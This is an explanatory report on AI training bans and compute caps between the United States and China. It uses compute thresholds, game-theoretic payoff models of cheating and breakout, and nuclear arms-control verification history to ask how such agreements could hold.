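# Cheating payoffs and breakout incentives under AI training bans and compute caps

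## What a training ban and a compute cap forbid

Governments could agree to slow or halt the development of artificial intelligence (AI) through a training ban or a compute cap. A training ban forbids all parties to train more capable general AI models, while a compute cap allows training up to a stated amount of computation. Most proposals start with the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are. Proponents mainly want to delay artificial superintelligence, AI that would far outperform people at every kind of thinking, because they doubt that anyone yet knows how to control it.

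Each government would have a reason to cheat, because one that trains in secret while the other holds back may come out ahead. Both know this, so neither can simply take the other's word. Whether an agreement could survive that depends heavily on what it counts and how much hardware it leaves in place, and a reader can learn little about either from the words "ban" and "cap".

### Why agreements count computation

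An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, computers process huge amounts of data and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. Developers begin with pre-training on a broad dataset and continue with post-training, which adapts the model to particular tasks. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Training and inference run on largely the same chips, so an agreement that forbids training but permits inference leaves in place the hardware needed for training.

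The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, one of which is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, about 990 trillion operations per second in a standard 16-bit number format. Speed and total are easy to confuse. They are related like this:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × time

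H100s roughly double their peak speed when they work in a coarser 8-bit format. At half of that peak, sixteen H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A data centre with 10,000 of them, at the same speed per chip, would perform 10^24 operations in a little over a day.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict this before training it, so they limit computation as a proxy. Operations can be counted, and they need physical equipment. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) gives this need for equipment as a main technical argument for checking AI agreements through computing power, because advanced AI cannot do without it and governments can control the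 movement of the hardware or modify its design. The supply chain is also narrow. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

### Ban and cap on one scale

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause a catastrophe. Its draft, by Scher and colleagues, is about as close to a full training ban as any detailed proposal, but it consists largely of numerical limits.

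| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^22 FLOP | The developer reports it in advance; US and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it |
| Post-training run above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Any training run above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must keep it in a declared, monitored facility |

The lowest threshold is meant to exempt hobbyists. Models trained with 10^22 FLOP had so far looked harmless, and few individuals own the sixteen chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) that could do such a run in a week. The upper limit of 10^24 FLOP is slightly below the training compute of models near the frontier in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose this limit because they did not expect models at that level to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time,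 even if those algorithms improved somewhat. The separate limit on post-training covers models that already exist. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many had openly released weights. A treaty could not recall those weights, but it could forbid large modifications to the models.

The definitions are broad on purpose. A "training run" includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, and any further training of a model older than the agreement counts as post-training. Operations in a coarser number format count in full, so a developer cannot reduce a run's counted compute by changing the format. A "cluster" includes chips in separate places if fast links connect them or if they work on one job together. The agreement's technical body could make exceptions for larger runs in areas such as medical technology or self-driving cars, unless the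 United States or China vetoed them.

A ban of this kind is therefore a very low compute cap. How restrictive it is depends on the date. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP using December 2026 methods would match one of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP using August 2025 methods, which is roughly what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model. If methods have improved faster, the same cap permits even more capable models.

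Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a fixed cap in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running one. The training cap is a thousand times MIRI's upper limit. At the rates used above, 100,000 H100s would take nearly four months to reach it. Aguirre's proposal also limits the speed of inference, which MIRI's training thresholds do not restrict.

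Plan A would limit AI capability with a ceiling that rises over time. It is the central recommendation of *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but is not a co-author, outlines the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then locate all existing chips, and then move nearly all of them into secure data centres that each side may audit. The planners think they could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Companies would keep training AI and computing capacity would keep growing under the ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same time and the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the two countries would pause at AI about as able as the most gifted humans and use it to work on the problem of control. In the scenario,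 superintelligence follows in 2040. The planners do not want a long standstill, mainly because they expect the agreement would then collapse before achieving anything.

A ceiling on capability avoids the main fault of a FLOP limit, which is that FLOP measures compute rather than what a model can do. But it faces the same difficulty that led Scher and colleagues to settle for FLOP. Inspectors would presumably have to test models during training and predict their capabilities well enough to stop a run before it crossed the ceiling. Plan A's planners hope transparency will make this possible. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post from inside the project, puts the chance of a great outcome at 95% for a well-executed ten-year Plan A, 50% for a ten-year slowdown that relies on harsh compute caps with no exceptions for safety research, and 20% for no slowdown. These are one planner's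 guesses about the planner's own plan, and the 95% depends heavily on the plan being well executed. Still, the gap between the first two figures reflects a drawback of blunt caps, which stop safety research along with everything else because inspectors can't tell the two apart.

### Four things a limit can cover

Most of the thresholds so far limit the size of a single training run. This kind of limit is the easiest to write down, and it covers the large runs that have produced the leading models. It doesn't stop a developer from running thousands of smaller experiments, each under the threshold, to find out which methods work best.

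To restrain that, an agreement would have to limit total research compute, meaning all the compute a country uses to develop AI over some period. The MIRI draft sets no such annual limit, but it addresses the problem indirectly. Every cluster above sixteen H100-equivalents is monitored, inspectors check that its chips are not being used for forbidden training or research, and runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques from an approved list.

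Installed compute means all the working AI chips in a country, including those that serve customers. MIRI's draft would have governments register these chips and track new ones, but not reduce their number. Scher and colleagues admit that this is a compromise. They want people to keep using existing AI models, and they accept that a country that decided to break the agreement would already have the hardware. Under Plan A, the stock of chips becomes much larger. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues instead for heavily restricting the supply of chips and putting less effort into holding back algorithms, and thinks that this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

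Research on algorithms is the hardest of the four to limit, since much of it consists of ideas. The reason to try is the threefold annual gain in efficiency. If a given capability takes a third as much computation each year, a fixed threshold allows more capable models each year, and inspectors have to look for ever smaller clusters. Sudden jumps are worse than steady progress because they come with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Their draft would therefore restrict research into more efficient training methods, better AI chips, and training spread over many locations, but not narrow applications such as medical diagnosis.

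Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress, though less severely, and this became the main dispute under the announcement. One critic argues that limits on data centres cannot save anyone if researchers remain free to publish, because somebody will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. A defender of the plan answers that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computation, in which case limiting chips slows that progress too. The disagreement depends on how much algorithms can improve without big experiments, and neither side offers much evidence. One of the planners worries that restricting what researchers may say would also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Another participant points out that secrecy would not settle matters between the two governments, because if both knew of an extremely efficient algorithm,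 either could run it without the other finding out.

### Covert programmes and open breakouts

A government can break any of these limits in two ways. The first is a covert programme, in which it trains in secret while claiming to comply. It might use chips hidden from the register, or run forbidden training in a declared data centre, disguised as ordinary customer service. The government gains only while the programme stays secret.

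In an open breakout, a state openly abandons the agreement and uses its declared chips for forbidden training, hoping to reach a decisive result before anyone can stop it. Lawful withdrawal, by contrast, requires twelve months' notice under the MIRI draft. During that time, the other parties may act to ensure the departing state does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

Covert cheating and open breakout call for different safeguards. Inspections and registers work against secrecy, but Scher and colleagues say their methods for finding covert violations do not prevent overt ones. For those they rely on enforcement, from sanctions up to, in the last resort, attacks on the facilities. A covert programme is limited by the size of the hidden chip stock, whereas an open breakout can use everything a country has installed. The four kinds of limit differ in how they address these two risks.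 A very low ceiling on training runs makes a secret run easier to spot, but it takes no chips away from a government willing to break the limit openly. Plan A lets the declared stock grow, which makes the potential breakout larger. It therefore includes arrangements for destroying new data centres if the deal collapses, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo.

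### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No agreement between the United States and China limits AI training, and there is no public sign that they are negotiating one. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials. The proposal left out export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington days later ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), but the two governments announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The bulletin on the outcome from Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentions no limits on training (*Urgent*, 2026).

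The American name for the talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", makes them sound more ambitious than they are. "Super intelligence" is Donald Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside the American one, uses only "AI Dialogue". EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent described the subjects of the talks as the assessment of advanced models before release, human oversight and incident warnings. A week later the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

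Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, Ng reported the same day (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). One market-news site, BigGo Finance, reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). That report is weak evidence of any deal, and guardrails need not include a limit on training. It is also unclear whether the round of talks planned for November took place. MIRI's suggested path to a treaty puts channels between officials and notice of major training runs in its second stage, and negotiations over verifiable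 limits on training in its third.

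## Write down the choice each government faces

Once an agreement is in force, each government can comply or secretly advance its AI beyond the limit, and it has to choose without knowing what its rival is doing. The table shows the four possible outcomes from one government's point of view.

| | Rival complies | Rival secretly advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Government complies** | C: mutual compliance | S: left behind |
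| **Government secretly advances** | T: unanswered breakout | R: open race |

C is the value of an agreement that both sides keep. T is the value of a breakout that the rival fails to answer in time. R is the value of an open race, whether the agreement collapsed or never existed. S is the value of complying while the rival pulls ahead.

### Four payoffs from one set of assumptions

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives all four payoffs from how much a government values survival and power, what AI development costs, and how likely a catastrophe is. In the baseline, survival is worth 1 and full strategic control is worth another 4. The two governments split control equally unless one breaks out alone, in which case it takes everything. Developing more capable AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if neither government advances, 20% if one does and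 40% if both do. A catastrophe destroys the value of survival and control alike, but the government has still paid its costs. So each payoff is:

chance of avoiding catastrophe × (survival + share of control) − cost

| Outcome | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Survival + control | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, mutual compliance | 0.9 | 1 + 2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| T, unanswered breakout | 0.8 | 1 + 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
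| R, open race | 0.6 | 1 + 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S, left behind | 0.8 | 1 + 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The inputs are illustrative, and Gan says there is no evidence for choosing the values of survival and control. The important features are the order of the payoffs and the size of the gaps between them.

With these numbers, a government does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. If the rival complies, advancing yields 3.2 instead of 2.5. If the rival advances, it yields 1.0 instead of 0.6. Both governments reason this way, so both advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both complied. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is hard to escape because T is above C, which gives even a government that fully trusts its rival a reason to cheat.

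### When fear of catastrophe removes the temptation

If C is instead larger than T, and R is still larger than S, neither side gains by cheating first. But each would still race if it expected the other to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone.

Gan's prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt if governments fear catastrophe enough. If the risk from a lone breakout rises from 20% to 34%, T falls to 0.66 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.5, the same as C. At any higher risk, a government does worse by cheating on a compliant rival than by complying too. But at a 38% risk, T is 2.3 and S is 0.42, and complying is the better choice only if the government is at least 74% sure that its rival is complying too. Inspections would still matter because they would supply that confidence.

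*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds the same switch in a simpler model of two countries racing for AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. If accelerating alone raised a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, and being first was worth 10 units more than being second, the expected gain would be 3 units. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm from acceleration, mainly the risk of catastrophe, is below 3 units. Above 3, mutual restraint becomes stable, though mutual acceleration remains stable too.

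The range in which trust decides the outcome may be wide. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a choice between pausing and racing to superintelligence, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced. Their formulas imply that, in a winner-takes-all contest between two evenly matched states, a state races even against a pausing rival if it thinks a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. It pauses even against a racing rival if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 8.9 times as bad. Between these values, it does whatever it expects its rival to do.

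Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing open letters, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes. These show concern, but they are little evidence of how a government would weigh a catastrophe against defeat by a rival.

### Aarne and Petrie's test

The payoffs so far treat a breakout as something the rival doesn't answer. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, instead assume that the rival abandons the agreement as soon as it detects a violation, which starts a race in which the cheater has a head start. They set the value of mutual compliance at 1 and use three other quantities:

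- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe.
- P(W given defection) is the probability that the first side to cheat wins the race.

Losing and catastrophe are both worth zero. Cheating therefore fails to pay if:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W given defection) < 1

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Multiplying 1.5 by the 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 1.35, so cheating isn't worthwhile if the cheater's chance of winning is below 1/1.35, or 0.74, which is odds of about three to one. Aarne and Petrie think inspections backed by secure chips could plausibly detect cheating fast enough to prevent such a lead.

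If winning is worth 2, the first two terms multiply to 1.8 and the limit falls to 0.56. The cheater would have a roughly even chance in the race that followed even if detected instantly, so there is almost no room for delay in detection. A 33% risk of catastrophe would bring the limit back to about 0.75. If the risk stays at 10% and winning is worth more than about 2.2, cheating is the better choice even when the rival notices immediately.

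So the test depends heavily on how ambitious a government is. Aarne and Petrie estimate U(W) at between 2 and 10 for a state that values territory and resources in proportion to their amount, and close to 1 for a state content with what it has. They use 1.5 as a compromise. They base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. Their figure is higher because the survey did not assume an uncontrolled race.

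Aarne and Petrie's condition also implies that a government never gains by cheating, even if it is certain of victory, when P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W). (They give this threshold as 1/U(W), which is a slip.) For U(W) = 1.5, the threshold is one-third. At their P(doom) of 10%, a government certain of victory would get 1.35 by cheating and 1 by complying. They call the stable case a stag hunt, but in this example it depends on the prospect of detection as well as the fear of catastrophe. Without the prospect of detection, the governments would be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

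The model's most important limitation, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, is that it treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Most governments would presumably rather be subordinate to another state than see humanity destroyed. If losing the race without a catastrophe were worth 0.5 instead of zero, the 0.74 in their example would fall to 0.61, because a failed gamble would hurt the cheater less.

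The model also has no minor violations, and any detected violation ends the agreement. In practice, a refused inspection or private research into ways around the chip controls would fall somewhere between compliance and defection. The model also assumes that P(doom) is fixed, but a cheater with an overwhelming lead could slow down and use the time to make its AI safer. The model therefore probably overstates how well extreme danger deters cheating.

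### Joining and complying are separate decisions

When a government decides whether to join, it compares C with R, the race it would face without an agreement. Once inside, it compares C with the prospect of T. An agreement can pass one test and fail the other.

In Gan's baseline, joining raises a government's payoff from 1.0 to 2.5. Of that 1.5 gain, 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. Neither government would accept monitoring that lowered its payoff by more than 1.5, because it would then do better to stay out. Cheating would raise a government's payoff from 2.5 to 3.2, so the chance of detection has to be high enough to cancel that 0.7 gain.

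Some governments would refuse to join an agreement in the first place. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player earns 2 per round if both develop AI unsafely and 1 if both develop it safely. Ignoring the risk of disaster, both players prefer to race, so they gain nothing from an agreement. Game theorists call this a deadlock. Over the whole game, each player gets 59 if both play safe, and 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster if both play unsafe. An agreement is therefore worth having only if the risk of disaster is above about 13%. Two governments that both put the risk at 5% would prefer racing to even a perfectly verified ban.

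A state that is ahead may also refuse to join the agreement. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning an open race, its expected payoff in Aarne and Petrie's example is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 outside the agreement and 1 inside. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above 17%, or if the follower offered concessions worth more than 0.08.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, the leader is more willing to pause than the follower. If the leader's advantage gives it a 73% chance of winning when both sides pause, it will join once a catastrophe seems about 0.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The follower will join only once a catastrophe seems 2.8 times as bad. The results differ because Aarne and Petrie give both sides the same value under the agreement, so the leader gives up its advantage by joining. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader keeps its advantage during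 a pause, and racing is the follower's best chance of overtaking.

### Does racing defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence, the decisive military advantage it would give its owner, is also a reason not to race. Rivals who expect that advantage have a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Losing control of such a powerful system would also threaten the state that built it, and the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions. The paper concludes that rational states are in a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race, partly because racing makes a rival more likely to race.

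In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too, so even fairly poor verification would be enough. But this conclusion depends on the gap between 10 and 2, which they chose for illustration. They also concede that danger alone doesn't stop a race. In another example, the United States builds superintelligence despite a 10% risk of losing control of it, because it sees a 20% risk that China will build one if the United States doesn't.

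*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) extends this argument by noting that a catastrophe would hit the state that deploys second as hard as the one that deploys first. However large the harm, it therefore cancels out when a government compares going first with going second. Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race if a government trusts its own project more than its rival's. If it thinks its own has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 60%, going first seems to reduce the risk by 20 percentage points, and the worse the catastrophe would be, the more that reduction is worth.

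The harm from a catastrophe cancels out only if the rival will deploy regardless. Under a working agreement, a government that complies can expect nobody to deploy, so the harm doesn't cancel. Tan accepts this distinction and applies the argument to races already under way. Fear of catastrophe can therefore support an agreement while both sides believe in it, but may stop doing so once one decides the other is cheating.

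Another reply to Katzke and Futerman applies even if both governments are afraid. Suppose the governments set the limit at the level where further progress would do the two of them more harm than good. A small step beyond it adds a little risk for both but gives only the cheater a small lead, so it can benefit the cheater even though it harms the pair overall. More frightened governments would set a lower limit, but the same reasoning would apply there. Katzke and Futerman consider only a choice between building superintelligence and abstaining, which excludes such small steps.

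*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) does allow small steps, because each of its two firms can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum and change speed at any moment. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. A safety threshold rises at a fixed fraction of the maximum speed, and catastrophe is possible only when the more advanced firm is above it. In the model, the firms can't sustain restraint if the danger above the threshold is low. If the danger is intermediate, both restraint and racing are stable. If it is high, restraint is still stable but all-out racing isn't.

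In this model, a firm can always go slightly too fast, but its rival sees this at once and catches up, so the lead is brief. If rivals see new capabilities only after a delay, then at intermediate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. The incentive to slightly exceed the agreed level is therefore strongest when the excess is hard to see but still large enough to be useful.

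### Which payoffs a ban and a cap change

| Payoff | Training ban | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| C, mutual compliance | Less risk and lower development costs, but no benefits from better models | More benefits from AI, with more risk and higher costs |
| T, unanswered breakout | The rival stands still, so any secret progress creates a lead | The rival improves legally, so secret training has to outpace it |
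| R, open race | The race resumes from less capable AI | The race starts from more capable AI, perhaps with more chips in place |
| S, left behind | The complying side is stuck at the frozen level | The complying side has kept improving up to the cap |

Whether a cap makes mutual compliance more attractive than a ban does depends on what the permitted models are worth. Suppose a cap raised the risk of catastrophe under compliance from 10% to 15%, and the cost of complying from 0.2 to 0.4. In Gan's formula, C would fall from 2.5 to 2.15. The permitted models would have to bring each government benefits worth at least 0.35 to offset this.

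A ban can also raise C if it allows safety research. Gan considers an agreement in which both sides do the same amount of verified safety research. If this cut the risk under compliance from 10% to 6.8%, C would rise to 2.6. T, R and S would stay the same because the commitment would lapse as soon as either side cheated.

Fudenberg and Koh's model gives a reason to prefer a rising cap to a long halt, but only if safety research keeps up with the cap. The faster the safe limit rises, the less growth a firm gives up by respecting it. In the simplest version, where the danger is constant above the safety threshold, the paper's illustrative profit figures make restraint possible at a danger level of 1.0 if safety barely advances, 0.5 if it advances at half the maximum speed of development, and 0.1 at nine-tenths of that speed. Abraham and colleagues reach a related result for repeated decisions: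 cooperation is easier to sustain if measured development pays well in the meantime, compared with acceleration. A cap allows more of that income than a ban.

A ban freezes the gap between the two countries, whereas a fixed cap lets the follower catch up until it reaches the cap. Other things equal, a ban should be easier for the leader to accept, and a cap should be easier for the follower.

A limit that gives governments more reason to join may also give them more reason to cheat. Suppose a cap raised C by 0.3 and T by 0.6 compared with Gan's baseline. The gain from joining would grow from 1.5 to 1.8, and the temptation to cheat would grow from 0.7 to 1.0.

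## Find the smallest breach that would matter

A government gains the payoff T only if cheating puts it far enough ahead before its rival can answer. Many violations would never do that. An owner who kept seventeen H100s in an undeclared cluster would break the MIRI draft, but at the speed assumed earlier those chips would need nearly two years to reach the draft's upper limit for a training run. The agreement could survive if inspectors missed that cluster. What they must not miss is a breach for which:

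time the violator needs to gain an advantage < time until the rival finds out + time the rival needs to respond

American and Soviet negotiators faced the same problem with nuclear weapons. Their experience, and the theory developed around it, suggest that stricter limits make smaller breaches dangerous. It is less clear whether this holds for AI.

### Effective verification

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A week later Paul Nitze, who had led the American delegation when the talks began, explained what the Reagan administration meant by effective verification of such a treaty. The United States had to be sure that the Soviet Union had not exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", and had to detect any such violation in time to respond. Nitze's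 speech is among the papers in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988).

Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. Only inspections anywhere, at any time and with no right of refusal offered hope of guaranteeing that it had not, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors that right on American soil. But he argued that the Soviet Union could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the Americans noticing, and that without testing, training and maintenance the missiles would not be a significant military force. A single hidden missile would violate the treaty, but a violation would have to be much larger to matter.

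Earlier administrations had used almost the same test under the name "adequate verification", according to *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, said it put a cheater in a "double bind", because violations small enough to stay hidden would not be worth the political risk, and the United States would detect larger ones in time to act. Reagan's officials preferred "effective" because they wanted to sound more demanding, but Nitze's definition is hardly stricter than the old one.

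SIPRI describes a "legalistic" school, which held that a government might use minor breaches to test whether its rival would object, and that letting them pass would invite larger ones. A more suspicious school wanted proof that the Soviet Union was hiding nothing, which no inspection can provide. SIPRI favours judging breaches by their military effect, but concedes that people disagree about what counts as significant. A fairly large shift in numbers was tolerable to those who thought nuclear weapons were useful only for deterring a nuclear attack, but not to those who thought even a slight superiority helped a state coerce others.

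The same study shows how hard the military standard can be to defend in public. One proposal for ending the production of nuclear explosives required inspectors to detect secret production only if it exceeded 10% of the American stockpile over ten years. That threshold was only 1% a year, but it amounted to enough material for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown said that a president who defended this as adequate would probably be on the front page of the *New York Times*.

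### Why the same breach matters more under a stricter limit

Suppose two states may each keep 1,000 nuclear warheads, and one secretly keeps ten more. Even if each hidden warhead destroyed one of the rival's, the rival would still have 990 to retaliate with. If both states had instead promised to keep none, the ten hidden warheads would be the only ones in either country, and their owner could threaten ten cities without fear of nuclear retaliation.

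Brown's double bind does not hold in the second case, because a breach can be small enough to hide and still large enough to matter. If inspectors had a 1% chance of finding any given hidden warhead, independently of the others, they would have only about a 10% chance of finding at least one of ten, but would almost certainly find at least one of 800.

Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who advised the White House on science, argued in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the journal *Dædalus*, that each side should keep enough well-protected missiles to retaliate after a surprise attack. The smallest safe number depends on how many missiles the other side could hide, which depends on how good the inspections are. Governments could therefore begin with modest inspections and fairly large forces, and reduce the forces as the inspections improved. Later writers drew this relationship as the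 "Wiesner curve", which shows that more disarmament requires more inspection.

In Wiesner's example, each side keeps 200 missiles in concrete shelters. An attacker would need 1,000 missiles for a 90% chance of leaving its victim with no more than ten. It would therefore have to hide about 800 beyond its permitted 200, and Wiesner thought that even fairly light inspection would reveal them.

Wiesner's result is roughly what follows if each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. Five missiles aimed at one shelter would then leave it intact about 3% of the time. The table applies the same five-to-one attack to smaller forces. The figures for 50 and 20 missiles extend his example and do not come from his chapter.

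| Missiles allowed on each side | Missiles the attacker must hide | Victim's missiles left, on average | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 200 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 20 | 80 | 0.6 | 53% |

Cutting the permitted force from 200 to 20 reduces the necessary breach by nine-tenths. It also raises the chance of a perfect first strike from remote to about even. Wiesner warned against relying too much on such calculations because they are very sensitive to missile accuracy, which is hard to know. But whatever the exact odds, a smaller permitted force makes a perfect first strike more likely.

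In *A New Approach to Arms Control*, a 1983 essay in *Time*, Henry Kissinger turned the idea into a rule for choosing a limit. He wrote that the permitted total should be large enough that only a violation "too large to be hidden" could overwhelm it. Applying that rule requires an estimate of how much a cheater could hide. In 1960, Wiesner reported that physical evidence of past production would leave inspectors unsure about the equivalent of 50 to 500 large nuclear weapons. He suggested that each side might start with 100 to 400, so the uncertainty was about as large as the force itself. He hoped that further study and interviews with the people involved would reduce the uncertainty.

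*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) recommends a similarly gradual start for AI. Governments would set up an incomplete inspection system early, with legal powers to close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. Baker expects that, with this system and secure, affordable ways to check what chips are doing, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed.

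### Schelling on a disarmed world

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the modern theory of deterrence, doubted that fewer weapons always meant more safety. In their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*, he and Morton Halperin defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. On this view, a good agreement reduces each side's reasons to start a war, whether or not it reduces the number of weapons. Retaliatory weapons could even help keep the peace. In an essay on how to end a nuclear war, published alongside Wiesner's, Schelling described them as the only weapons that two major powers can use to enforce promises from each other.

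His 1962 article *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* considered the extreme case, in which nations had destroyed all their weapons but still knew how to make them. A serious crisis could then set off a race to rearm, and the stability of the disarmed world would depend on that race. Each side would have a strong reason to begin first if a short head start was enough to win, but would gain little by starting early if the slower side could still rebuild in time.

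Schelling was more pessimistic in *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009). He expected the former nuclear powers to keep plans for rebuilding their arsenals at short notice, and to have targets chosen for attacks on one another's nuclear facilities. Any crisis could then become a nuclear crisis, and the first country to rebuild a few weapons could coerce or strike the rest.

### The case for zero

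But a ban is easier to check than a limit, because a single banned item proves a violation. Under a limit of 1,000 missiles, an inspector who finds one still has to establish whether the total exceeds 1,000. Nitze made this point about START, the treaty on long-range weapons that the two governments were negotiating in 1987. He said it would need closer monitoring of factories than the INF Treaty, as well as inspections of suspect sites, because it would limit missiles instead of banning them. The treaty the two governments signed in 1991 came with a 74-page inspection protocol (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026).

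However, the INF Treaty banned only one class of missile. NATO planned to keep about 4,000 other nuclear warheads in Europe, so a few hidden Soviet missiles could not have disarmed NATO. The treaty is good evidence that a ban can be easier to inspect, but little evidence of how stable a world with no nuclear weapons would be.

The clear rule also helps only when inspectors find something. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) was fairly optimistic about confirming that states had dismantled the warheads they declared, but considered it much harder to show that they had no others. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* draws the same distinction. A state might hold back old weapons, make new ones from existing material, or produce the material itself in secret. The Stimson Center (1997) concluded that no inspection system could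 confirm that every state had complied, though a good one might reduce the doubt enough for governments to accept it in return for the benefits. The Stimson Center (2010) later expected confidence in compliance to grow over time.

Wiesner himself thought complete disarmament would make some parts of inspection easier. States with no forces to protect would not need military secrecy. Inspectors would not have to raise the alarm within minutes, as they would when watching for a missile attack, because most responses could take days, weeks or months. He guessed that the job would need no more inspectors than a system the West had proposed in 1958 just to warn of surprise attack. This complicates the Wiesner curve, because disarmament would make it easier for inspectors to look around but would also make anything they missed more dangerous.

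The strongest reason to think zero nuclear weapons could be stable is that the other side can rearm. Wiesner suggested keeping surplus weapons in depots under international supervision, so that their owners could take them back if somebody cheated. The Soviet Union argued that nobody could build a large secret force before others noticed and reacted. Former nuclear powers would also keep much of their ability to make weapons. Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017) point out that some versions of a nuclear-free world would be more resilient than others.

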